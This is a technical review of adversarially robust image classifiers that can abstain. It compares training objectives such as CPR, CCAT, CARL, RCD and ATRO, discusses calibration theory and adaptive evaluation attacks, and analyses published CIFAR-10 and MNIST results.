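The smallest perturbation found for each image averaged 14.99/255 when it only had to fool the classifier, and 38.58/255 when it also had to keep the rectified confidence above the median for the training images. That median is a demanding threshold, since half of the training images would fall below it. A system that accepts 95% of correct answers has a much lower threshold, so an attacker would probably need a smaller perturbation.

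The method's advantage over plain confidence disappeared in later tests by Chen and colleagues, who call it ATRR. When they attacked both heads together on CIFAR-10, its stratified risk was slightly higher than that of adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold.

### Why small perturbations can still cause rejection

The training objective rewards an accurate score even when that score is low. Suppose a system rejects when r is below 0.50 and classifies a clean image correctly with a confidence of 0.52. A perturbation of 1/255 lowers the confidence to 0.49 without changing the answer. The ideal factor is still 1, so r is 0.49 and the system rejects the perturbed image. The rejection loss is as low as it can be for that value of t, but the image counts as an error under R(f, α) for any inner radius of 1/255 or more.

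Training also never searches for this kind of failure, because PGD looks for points within ε that raise the classification loss, not for points within αε that the system would reject. The objective does not depend on the rejection threshold or on the size of the perturbation.

A developer could add a penalty for rejections inside the inner radius. Let s be the rejection threshold and p(y | x′) the probability of the true class at a perturbed point x′. One possible penalty is

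E[ max over x′ within αε of max(0, s − A(x′) p(y | x′)) ]

If s is above 1/2 and the penalty is zero for an image, then the true class has a probability above 1/2 and the rectified confidence is at least s everywhere in the inner ball. The system therefore accepts every point in that ball and classifies it correctly. If s is 1/2 or lower, a wrong class could still have the highest probability, and the classification loss would have to prevent that.

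The gradient of this penalty has to reach the classifier because, in the example, A is already 1 and only a higher probability for the true class can prevent the rejection. The penalty also needs its own PGD search within αε, which would nearly double the computation needed for training. Pang and colleagues did not include such a term in their experiments, so its effect on clean accuracy and on mistakes between the two radii is unknown.

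Minimising a smooth penalty may also fail to minimise the risk it replaces. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Bao and colleagues that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. When two classes are almost equally likely, minimising such a loss pushes scores towards zero, where a small perturbation can change the answer. A developer would therefore still need to measure R(f, α) after training, however low the penalty is.

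### Later work on learned rejection scores

Researchers still train separate heads to predict a network's mistakes. *TCPα* (2026), on music classification, follows ConfidNet in keeping the classifier fixed and training a small head to predict a target computed from the label. *TCPα* changes that target to control the margin between right and wrong answers. *Learning to Verify* (2026) lists models with separate prediction and rejection heads among the established approaches to adversarial inputs.

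Plain confidence is still the standard comparison. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls it the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's errors, and finds that scores designed to detect unfamiliar kinds of input are often considerably worse at predicting them.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) combines adversarial training with rejection and tests the results under AutoAttack. One of its measures is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For ordinary adversarial training, this was 86.78% on clean images and 97.49% under AutoAttack. The figure is probably higher under attack because AutoAttack leaves the images it fails to fool unperturbed and doesn't try to raise the score of the others, as in the 84.32% result for rectified confidence. The increase probably doesn't mean that the attack made mistakes easier to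 recognise.

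## Other ways to train a classifier that may reject

Training with rectified confidence does not penalise rejections close to the clean image. Other methods set a loss for rejection from the start, and they differ mainly in how that loss depends on distance. That dependence largely determines the values of α at which the trained classifier does well.

### An objective with two radii

In their 2021 workshop paper, Chen and colleagues proposed stratified adversarial training with rejection, a method designed for the stratified risk itself. An objective for this risk needs two searches per training image, one within each radius.

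Suppose the network has an extra output class, "abstain", and let p_true and p_abstain be the probabilities it gives to the true class and to abstaining. A simple objective with this structure is the average over images of A + λB, where

A = max over x′ within αε of −log p_true(x′)

B = max over x″ within ε of −log(p_true(x″) + p_abstain(x″))

Inside the inner radius, only a correct answer keeps the loss low. Between the radii, abstaining is as good as answering correctly.

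Each term controls one kind of error. If A is below log 2 (about 0.693), the true class has probability above 1/2 throughout the inner ball, so the network answers correctly there. If B is below log 1.5 (about 0.405), the true class and "abstain" together have probability above 2/3 at every point within ε. At least one of those two therefore has probability above 1/3, while the wrong classes together have less than 1/3, so the network never gives a wrong answer within ε. An image that counts as an error must break at least one of these limits, so R(f, α) is at most the average of A/0.693 + B/0.405.

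For example, suppose the network rejects a perturbed image with p_true = 0.2 and p_abstain = 0.7. Its ordinary cross-entropy loss is −log 0.2 = 1.609, while its combined loss in B is −log 0.9 = 0.105. With ε = 8/255, α = 1/4 and λ = 1, only the outer search can reach the image if it is 6/255 from the clean one, so it contributes 0.105. If it is 1/255 away, both searches can reach it, and it contributes both losses, for a total of 1.714.

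The drawback is that the developer must choose α before training. A developer who knows the rejection loss could instead draw a new α for each batch, using the weights that turn R(f, α) into the total robust loss. For the linear ramp, α would be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But Chen and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the rejection loss is unknown during training, and they list CPR's independence from this loss as an advantage. That is probably why they moved from a training objective to a check at prediction time, although the 2023 paper does not compare the two methods.

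### Abstaining at any distance

Laidlaw and Feizi had already used the combined loss in 2019, in a method called Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL). They looked for a loss that approaches zero when either the true class or "abstain" has a probability near 1, and that grows without limit when both probabilities approach zero. The negative logarithm of their sum was one of two losses they tried. CARL minimises

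E[ −log p_true(x) + λ × max over x′ within ε of −log(p_true(x′) + p_abstain(x′)) ]

This is the two-radius objective with α = 0, because ordinary cross-entropy applies only to the clean image. The second term does not depend on distance, so the example image has a combined loss of 0.105 at 6/255, 1/255 and 0.001/255. A network that answers correctly up to 2/255 before abstaining can therefore have the same loss as one that abstains after the slightest change. Nothing in CARL's objective controls how quickly the network's risk rises with α.

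A useful training example has to make the network predict a wrong class rather than abstain. Laidlaw and Feizi adapted PGD and DeepFool (which steps towards the nearest decision boundary) into six attacks designed to produce such examples. They trained with some of these and tested with all six.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, CARL had lower natural and adversarial errors than a rejection band around an adversarially trained classifier. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest three reasons:

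- A band has the same width everywhere, although some regions may need a wider one.
- Learning the classes and the rejection region together allows a simpler boundary.
- An input can deserve rejection without being near a boundary, and CARL networks usually abstain on images of pure noise.

However, those two errors leave out rejections of perturbed images, so the comparison doesn't show whether CARL also outperforms the band when α is above 0.

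### A reject class that the network hardly uses

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter proposed robust classification with detection (RCD) in 2021. It also adds a reject class, but its objective has three parts. As Chen and colleagues write it, these are the cross-entropy on the clean image, the largest cross-entropy within ε, and the largest value within ε of

min{ −log(p_true / (1 − p_reject)), −log(p_reject / (1 − p_true)) }

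The first expression in the minimum is low when the true class is more probable than the wrong classes, and the second is low when "reject" is more probable than the wrong classes. For the example image, with p_reject = 0.7, they are 0.405 and 0.134, so this part of the loss is 0.134.

But the ordinary cross-entropy within ε is still 1.609 for the same image. Both inside the inner radius and between the radii, rejecting the image is better than misclassifying it with high confidence but much worse than classifying it correctly. The whole objective is therefore closest to α = 1, even though one of its terms does not penalize rejection.

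The trained networks fit this reading. When Chen and colleagues trained RCD, it rejected no clean test images on MNIST or SVHN and 2.07% on CIFAR-10. Its total robust loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.533 for every step and ramp loss they tried, so its robustness curve was practically flat, which means the adversary could cause mistakes but hardly any extra rejections.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues designed the original method to provide proofs of robustness, so they minimised a provable upper limit on the loss. They gave clean images a weight of 2 on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' version used PGD instead and gave clean images a weight of 1, which worked better for them than weights of 2 or more.

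### A fixed cost for every rejection

ATRO, or adversarial training with a rejection option, is a 2020 method by Kato and colleagues. It trains a classifier and a separate rejection function at the same time, both under attack. A rejection has a fixed cost c, as in Chow's rule. An image costs 1 if the adversary can get a wrong answer accepted within ε, and c if the adversary can cause only a rejection. Let W be the share of images in the first group. The quantity to minimise is then

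total loss = (1 − c) × W + c × R(f, 1)

This objective has no inner radius. It favors a correct answer at every distance up to ε and penalizes a rejection at 1/255 as much as one at 8/255. With c close to 1, it suits α = 1. Lowering c puts more weight on avoiding mistakes and less on avoiding rejections, but the penalty for a rejection still doesn't depend on distance. The objective suits applications such as the app store, where an attacker may be trying to cause rejections.

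A low c creates a different problem, because a classifier that rejects everything has a total loss of exactly c. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench fails on about 25% of images at 8/255, so if c is 0.2, rejecting every image has a lower total loss than using that model without a reject option. CARL avoids this by applying the full cross-entropy loss to clean images.

### Lowering confidence as the perturbation grows

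Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz, Hein and Schiele published in 2020, has no reject class and relies on a confidence threshold. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. The other half consists of perturbed images, and the label of each is a mixture of the true class and a uniform distribution over all classes. At distance r, the true label has weight

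(1 − r/ε)^10

This weight has the same form as the ramp rejection loss with t = 10, but here it sets the network's target confidence. With ten classes, the target probability of the true class is the weight plus a tenth of the remainder. The last column of the table gives the risk that Chen and colleagues measured on MNIST with ε = 0.3.

| Distance as a share of ε | Weight of the true label | Target probability of the true class | R(f, α) with α at this share |
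|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.168 |
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.172 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.926 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.197 | 1.000 |

The sharp rise in CCAT's risk follows from its training targets. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, a network that matched these targets exactly would reject images perturbed by 0.05ε. CCAT trains the network to have low confidence both between the radii and in nearly all of the inner ball, so it is suitable only when α is 0 or very close to it. Even a ramp rejection loss with t = 10 puts 60% of its weight on α above 0.05, where CCAT's risk is at least 0.926.

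The method is meant to protect against attacks not used in training. The network can continue to give nearly uniform probabilities beyond ε, whereas ordinary adversarial training does not constrain its output there. A developer who needs an inner radius could keep the full label up to αε and lower the target only beyond it. The network would then have to stay confident on perturbed images within αε, which is as hard as ordinary adversarial training at that radius.

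### When a smooth loss leads to the wrong classifier

The smooth substitutes in all these objectives are called surrogate losses. A surrogate is calibrated if, for each input separately, bringing its expected value close to the minimum also brings the expected true loss close to its minimum. This meaning of "calibrated" is unrelated to confidence calibration in CCAT.

Shah and colleagues considered two classes, +1 and −1, and a linear classifier with a score s whose absolute value is the input's Euclidean distance from the boundary. The classifier rejects when this distance is at most ρ, so the rule is an exact rejection band. Each rejection adds a fixed loss c below 1/2, as in ATRO, and the adversary can change s by up to ε.

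Let ρ = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.2, and let u be the probability that the input is positive. The expected true loss for a score of 0 or more is as follows.

| Score s | Worst outcome if positive | Worst outcome if negative | u = 0.7 | u = 0.8 | u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | rejection | rejection | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | rejection | wrong answer | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
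| Above 0.4 | correct answer | wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The best score jumps from 0.2 or less to above 0.4 as u rises past 0.8, and a calibrated surrogate must make the same jump.

A convex surrogate can't do this. Suppose the surrogate φ depends only on the score multiplied by the label. Its expected value is uφ(s) + (1 − u)φ(−s), which is convex in s if φ is. As u passes 0.8, the score that minimises this value would have to jump over the middle range. By continuity, at u = 0.8 there would be one minimum at 0.2 or below and another at 0.4 or above. A convex function with two minima is equally low everywhere between them, so minimising the surrogate could give a score of 0.3, with an expected true loss of 0.36 instead of 0.20.

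Shah and colleagues proved that no differentiable convex surrogate of this kind is calibrated, but they put the jump at u = 1/2, which appears to be a mistake. At u = 0.6, rejecting has a loss of 0.2 and answering has a loss of 0.4, so Chow's rule still rejects, and their formula for the excess loss is consistent with this. Their conclusion also follows from the argument above, which puts the jump at u = 1 − c.

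The mistake does affect the replacements they propose, which are non-convex losses with two smoothed steps. They conjecture that these losses are calibrated and offer plots for c = 0.2 as evidence. But at the settings they favour, the surrogate leads the classifier to answer when u is only slightly above 1/2, where a calibrated surrogate would lead it to reject. The plots are therefore evidence against calibration at those settings.

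A second theorem rules out surrogates whose expected value rises to a single peak and then falls as the score increases. Such a function is smallest at one end of the range of scores, but an ambiguous input should get a score in the middle, where the classifier rejects. Bao and colleagues showed in 2020 that surrogates with this shape can be calibrated when the classifier cannot reject.

These theorems do not cover CARL's loss, which depends on several network scores and is not convex in them. A CARL loss below the limit of 0.405 still guarantees that the network gives no wrong answer within ε. Calibration matters when no classifier can bring the loss that low, for example because the labels are ambiguous.

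### Training the rejector separately

The theory is more encouraging when there is no adversary. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) introduces surrogate losses for classifiers with any number of classes and a fixed rejection cost. Mao proves that if the surrogate loss is close to the lowest value possible for a given family of classifiers, the true loss is close to its lowest value too. Some of these guarantees cover two-stage training, in which a developer first trains the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and then trains a rejector for it. According to earlier work that Mao reviews, a separate rejector can be better than a confidence threshold because a threshold is generally optimal only if the classifier itself is.

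*Learning to Verify* (2026) keeps an ordinary classifier fixed and trains a copy of it as a "verifier". For each training image, a seven-step PGD search within 8/255 looks for a perturbation that moves the classifier to a chosen wrong class and lowers the verifier's probability for the true class. The verifier learns to predict the true class on both the perturbed and the clean images. The system rejects an input when the verifier's probability for the classifier's answer is too low. A prediction needs only one pass through each network.

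On CIFAR-10, the system rejected about 5.5% of clean images. In attacks aimed at both networks, the verifier accepted 57% of the perturbed images that fooled the classifier. For a Euclidean attack of a kind not used in training, it accepted 96%.

The verifier can answer correctly only where the fixed classifier does, even though the verifier's loss favours the true class at every distance up to ε, as α = 1 would require. If a change of 1/255 makes that classifier wrong, the verifier can at best reject the input, which is still an error when α is 1/8 or more. R(f, α) therefore can't be lower than the classifier's own standard robust error at radius αε. The same limit applies to any rejection rule added to a fixed classifier, including CPR, so a developer who needs correct answers throughout the inner radius has to make the classifier itself robust there.

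## Measuring the risk and reading the published comparisons

A published value of R(f, α) depends on the attacks used in the evaluation as well as on the classifier, because evaluators can count only the failures they find.

### Two searches for every input

The two kinds of error in R(f, α) tend to occur at different points, because a classifier usually rejects an input when it is unsure but accepts a misclassified input only when it is confident in the wrong label. Chen and colleagues therefore search twice around each test image, within αε for a point that the classifier rejects (the inner search) and within ε for a point that it accepts and misclassifies (the outer search).

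The outer search doesn't depend on α, so the evaluator can run it once for the whole robustness curve. The inner search has to run again for each α, except at α = 0, where the evaluator only checks whether the classifier rejects the clean image.

Failing to find a perturbation that causes an error does not prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. The measured risk is therefore a lower bound on the true risk, and a classifier may look better than others only because the attacks on it were weaker.

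### Fitting the search to the rejection rule

Suppose a ten-class classifier rejects images when its confidence is below 0.7, and an attacker has two perturbed copies of a dog photograph. On copy A, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 and "cat" 0.40, with the rest spread over the other classes. On copy B, it gives "dog" 0.15 and "cat" 0.80. An ordinary PGD attack picks copy A because its cross-entropy loss is higher (4.61 versus 1.90). But the classifier rejects copy A and accepts copy B as a cat, so an evaluator who tested only copy A would miss the error.

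The outer search should therefore look for a wrong class with high confidence. Chen and colleagues search once for each wrong class and keep the strongest result. When the rejection score is rectified confidence, they raise the product of the wrong class's probability and the learned factor. The inner search instead lowers the score the classifier uses to accept an input. If the network has a separate reject class, the inner search raises the probability of that class.

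CPR is harder to attack because its response depends on where its own search for a nearby change of class ends. Call this end point T(x), and let p_j be the probability of class j. To get wrong class j accepted, the outer search maximises

log p_j(x″) + log p_j(T(x″))

so that the wrong answer is still there after the check. One of the inner searches instead maximises log p_j(x′) − log p_j(T(x′)), which encourages the answer to change during the check.

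T has no simple formula to differentiate. Chen and colleagues compute T(x) exactly, but when they work out the gradient, they treat T(x) as if it moved by the same amount as x. This is reasonable when the consistency radius is small, but it could make the attack weaker than it needs to be.

These searches take a lot of computation. Each takes 200 steps and runs with three step sizes from each of six starting points, the clean image and five random ones. With nine wrong classes, one outer search takes about 32,000 steps per image, and in an attack on CPR each step includes a full run of the check.

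Palumbo and colleagues compared attacks on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that rejects inputs near its decision boundary. Its robust accuracy with detection was 59.2% under AutoAttack, 52.4% under PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and 45.8% under an attack designed for the rejection rule. This last attack also rewards perturbed images for being far from the boundary. AutoAttack is normally the strongest of these tests, but here it overstated robustness by at least 13 percentage points.

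### Why evaluators combine several searches

Chen and colleagues tried three inner searches against CPR. The table gives the percentage of images on which CPR still succeeded at α = 1. All results use the same combined outer search. "AT" is plain adversarial training.

| Inner search | MNIST, AT | MNIST, TRADES | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence at x′ | 50.9 | 7.6 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
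| Low confidence at x′ and T(x′) | 12.3 | 5.1 | 48.3 | 51.1 |
| Different answers at x′ and T(x′) | 65.8 | 0.4 | 48.5 | 53.1 |

The search for different answers was the strongest against the TRADES network on MNIST and the weakest against the other MNIST network. Used alone, it would have put the other network's robustness at 65.8% instead of at most 12.3%. Nobody could have predicted this from the formulas, so it is safest to run all the searches and count an image as an error if any of them succeeds.

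The outer searches differed less. For the TRADES network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with detection was 61.5% when measured with AutoAttack alone and 57.2% with the search designed for CPR. Combining these two with a third search gave 57.1%.

### How a stronger search changed the results for CCAT

The published results for CCAT show how much a weak search can overstate robustness. Its developers tested it with a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. Chen and colleagues trained CCAT networks with the original settings and attacked them with both that search and their own search for confident mistakes. The table gives robust accuracy with detection, in percent.

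| Dataset and ε | Original search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 |

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, CCAT would have ranked well ahead of every other method in the comparison under the original search, but it ranked last under the stronger search. The best of the other methods reached 21.9%.

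The original search ran for 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points, while each run of the stronger search took only 200 steps. But the stronger search tried every wrong class separately and used several step sizes.

Where an attack searches may matter too. CCAT lowers the network's confidence as the perturbation grows, so confident mistakes may be easier to find well inside the permitted region than at its edge. Chen and colleagues start their searches at random distances from the clean image and keep the best point found at any step.

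A separate group, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), found similar weaknesses. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* reports that CCAT wrongly accepted 36.5% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at only 3/255, using an attack that CCAT's own developers had proposed. CCAT also rejected 78.6% of test images with added random noise of 1/255, while an ordinary network classified 92.4% of the same noisy images correctly. Random noise was enough to find these unwanted rejections, without an inner search.

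*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which uses CCAT as its comparison method, still presents the older view that CCAT reliably rejects perturbed inputs.

### The 2023 comparison

Chen and colleagues compared CPR with five other methods on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10: plain adversarial training and TRADES, each with a confidence threshold; CCAT; rectified confidence; and RCD, which adds a reject class. They trained each defence for perturbations up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, then tested it at that size and at a larger one. The table gives the total robust loss for a step rejection loss with α₀ = 0.05, which equals R(f, 0.05); lower is better.

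| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, confidence | 0.085 | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.882 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.472 | 0.874 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.926 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RCD | 0.135 | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.903 | 0.533 | 0.905 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.885 | 0.513 | 0.887 |
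| AT, CPR | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.442 | 0.853 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.813 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every column, with either base classifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduces the TRADES network's loss from 0.500 to 0.429, so the adversary can cause a loss on 71 fewer images per 1,000.

The attacks used only the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, so a measured risk near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. The gap between TRADES with CPR and TRADES with a confidence threshold is unlikely to be due to chance in which images were sampled. The gap between rectified confidence and plain adversarial training with a threshold is only 12 images, which is weak evidence about which is better.

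Chen and colleagues trained and tested each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also used small networks: LeNet, a 1980s design, for MNIST, and the 20-layer ResNet-20 for the colour images. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much CPR would add to the much larger networks at the top of RobustBench.

The researchers set every method's threshold to reject the same share of correctly classified validation images as CPR does, but the total number of rejections still differed. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, RCD rejected 2.1%, TRADES with CPR 9.6%, and plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold 13.0%. Rejections of clean images count as errors in R(f, α), so rejecting more of them doesn't give a method an unfair advantage in the table.

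For the colour images, α₀ = 0.05 gives an inner radius smaller than one colour step, so those columns hardly test rejection of small perturbations. The linear ramp loss is a better test because it uses the whole curve. With that loss, TRADES with CPR still did best on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.457 at 8/255 compared with 0.507 for TRADES with a confidence threshold.

Chen and colleagues designed both CPR and the attacks on it, which is a reason for caution. But they attacked CPR with three inner and three outer searches, and each of the other methods with only one inner and two outer searches. If that imbalance affected the ranking, it probably favoured the other methods.

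### What the "7.3%" means

The abstract of the 2023 paper reports that CPR reduces the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 "by at least 7.3%". This is a relative reduction. It comes from the test at 16/255 with the ramp loss and t = 2, where the best other method had a loss of 0.849 and TRADES with CPR had 0.787:

(0.849 − 0.787) / 0.849 = 7.3%

The absolute reduction is 6.2 percentage points, and the remaining loss is close to four fifths of the maximum. The "at least" holds only for the rejection losses in the paper's main table. With the linear ramp, which is in the supplement, the loss fell from 0.849 to 0.800, a relative reduction of 5.8%. The relative reductions were larger at 8/255, where the step loss in the table above fell by 14% and the linear ramp loss fell by 10%.

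CPR's narrow rejection band partly explains why so much loss remains at 16/255. Without a reject option, the TRADES network had 48.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack. If that figure is right, the theorem on rejection bands implies that an exact band of 8/255 would give at least 48.7% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. CPR used a band of only 1.4/255 and reached 21.9%. But the wider band would have rejected the clean images, about a third of the total, that are correctly classified but lie within 8/255 of the boundary.

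### The exception on MNIST

CPR did worse than a simple confidence threshold on MNIST when rejecting larger perturbations still carried a substantial penalty. The table compares the two rules for TRADES networks at ε = 0.3.

| Rejection loss | TRADES, confidence | TRADES, CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| Ramp, t = 3 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
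| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.095 | 0.292 |

With the linear ramp, CPR's loss was about three times as high. At α = 1, the search for different answers reduced the robustness of the TRADES network with CPR to 0.4%, compared with 89.3% for the same network without a reject option. Combining the searches cannot raise the 0.4% figure. With CPR, the network's robustness at α = 0 was 95.8%, so the adversary could force a rejection, but not a mistake, on at least 95% of the images. This would be a serious problem for the app store whose attackers want to fill the review queue.

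Distances to the decision boundary probably explain this collapse. Without rejection, the TRADES network's robust accuracy fell from 89.3% at 0.3 to zero at 0.4, so the boundary must be between 0.3 and 0.4 away from most digits. CPR's consistency radius on MNIST was 0.1, so an adversary needed to move most digits by only 0.2 to 0.3 to get them rejected, but by more than 0.4 to get a wrong answer accepted. Rejecting inputs within 0.1 of the boundary made CPR very vulnerable to forced rejections at 0.3, but also protected it at 0.4, where every method without CPR except CCAT failed completely.

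The 0.292 estimate is rough because it relies on interpolation between α = 0.5 and α = 1, while the distances above suggest that most rejections begin only at about α = 0.67. If the boundary distances are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, the true loss would be around 0.2, still about twice the loss of the confidence threshold.

### Re-evaluations since 2023

No independent group appears to have re-tested CPR between 2024 and late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Palumbo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the CPR paper. The network they attacked with different losses uses nearly the same rule as CPR, with a rejection radius of 2/255. Its robust accuracy with detection is 45.8%, well below the 56.7% that Chen and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training with CPR. The training and the radius differ, so this doesn't show that the earlier figure is wrong. Elsewhere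 in their paper, Palumbo and colleagues report 63.4% for adversarial training with rejection, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the settings. Running their search against the original CPR networks would help to show whether the 56.7% figure is correct.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of that paper, cites another defence that failed under stronger attacks. This defence combined rejection with access to the unlabelled test inputs and had a theoretical guarantee. In the 2023 version's experiments, its robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was only 14.5%.

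*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests a related check that makes six mild changes to an image, such as a small rotation, blur or JPEG compression, and measures how much the prediction changes. Unlike CPR, it doesn't search for the worst nearby point. On clean images, the check was worse than softmax confidence at identifying mistakes in every family of models, and for one group of networks it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

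The check was more useful under attack. Kalita and Singh measured the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. At 2/255, this was 0.83 for the consistency check and 0.37 for confidence, which means that attacked images tended to have higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then changed the classifier's answer much less often.

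This is encouraging for consistency checks in general, but a stratified classifier must classify images with small perturbations correctly rather than separate attacked images from clean ones. With ε = 8/255 and α = 1/4, a perturbation of 2/255 is within the inner radius. A perfect detector of such perturbations would reject every one of them and have a risk of 1.

*Learning to Verify* tested each of its detectors with attacks aimed at that detector. Under attacks within 8/255, confidence thresholds on networks without adversarial training accepted 97% to nearly 100% of the adversarial images across three datasets, while the paper's own verifier accepted 51% to 57%. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 53.8% when it was trained on attacks aimed at it and 99.8% when it was not.

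These percentages count only images that already fool the classifier, so they are not directly comparable with R(f, 0), but the CIFAR-10 figure can be roughly converted. The classifier was right on 93% of clean images, the attacks fooled it on nearly all of those, and the verifier accepted 57% of the resulting adversarial images. The classifier's robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most about 40%, compared with 57.1% for TRADES with CPR.

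*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compares many adversarial training methods using the same networks, data augmentation and three random seeds. Several methods that improved robust accuracy made the classifier's uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong, so a developer can't assume that a more robust base classifier will also be better at choosing which inputs to reject. But the study doesn't include CPR or rectified confidence, and it relies mainly on AutoAttack.

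### Judging a new claim

A developer reading about a new defence should first look for the whole robustness curve, including α = 1. Reporting only the result at α = 0 would have hidden CPR's collapse on MNIST. The measurements should also be closely spaced wherever the curve rises steeply, or the total loss will depend on how the researchers interpolated between them.

The paper should also report the rejection rate on clean images, both for all of them and for the ones the base classifier gets right. This matters most when the main result is accuracy on accepted images, because a classifier can raise that accuracy by rejecting more images.

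The attacks need an inner and an outer search, both designed around the defence's own rejection rule. A good paper reports the results of each search separately, as Chen and colleagues did for CPR. A result from AutoAttack alone is best read as a loose upper limit on robustness. Tramèr's reduction provides a quick check on other results. The 57.1% for TRADES with CPR at 8/255 passes this check because it is well below the 2021 limit of 79%.

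Finally, the researchers should train the defence several times. In *Learning to Verify*, the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that the verifier accepted had a standard deviation of three percentage points across three training runs. If CPR and the defences compared with it vary as much, chance could account for a good part of the seven-point gap on CIFAR-10. CPR's lead is more believable because it also appears on SVHN and with both base classifiers, but repeated runs are needed to measure its size.

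## Judging whether abstention eases the conflict between accuracy and robustness

Training a classifier to resist attack usually makes it less accurate on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model on RobustBench is about 6 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended networks. A reject option might ease this tradeoff by letting the classifier decline the hardest inputs instead of having to get them right.

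"Ease" could mean three things, and each needs different evidence. The first is that adding a rejection rule to a trained model raises robustness more than it lowers clean accuracy. The second is that a model with such a rule does better than one retrained to answer every input. The third is that rejection removes the conflict altogether. Published results support the first claim when the penalty for rejecting larger perturbations is low, leave the second mostly untested, and count against the third.

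### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2019 that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a classifier can become very accurate by combining many features that are each weakly related to the class, but a robust classifier has to ignore those features.

Suppose every input has class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

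An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, which reduces the accuracy of its sign to 0.1%. The same change barely affects the strong feature, which stays 90% accurate. A developer can therefore choose 99.9% clean accuracy with almost no robustness, or 90% accuracy both with and without the attack.

### What a rejection band costs and saves

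Laidlaw and Feizi worked out what happens when a finished classifier rejects every input within a distance g of its decision boundary. Define an input's signed margin as its distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier gets the input wrong. Let F(r) be the share of clean inputs with a signed margin of at most r. Then

clean error = F(g)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − g)

As before, clean error includes rejections of clean inputs, while adversarial error counts only accepted wrong answers.

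The first formula holds because the classifier accepts a clean input and labels it correctly only if the signed margin is above g. The second holds because moving an input by some distance changes its signed margin by at most that distance, and the classifier accepts a wrong answer only where the signed margin is below −g. An adversary with radius ε can therefore succeed only on inputs that start with a signed margin below ε − g.

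For example, a classifier might get 10 of 100 images wrong, with ε = 8/255. Of the 90 it gets right, 5 lie within 2/255 of the boundary, 10 between 2/255 and 4/255, 15 between 4/255 and 6/255, 20 between 6/255 and 8/255, and 40 further away. If the adversary can reach the limit in the second formula, the errors are as follows.

| Band width g | Clean errors | Adversarial errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
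| 0 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 2/255 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| 4/255 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 6/255 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 8/255 | 60 | 10 | 70 |

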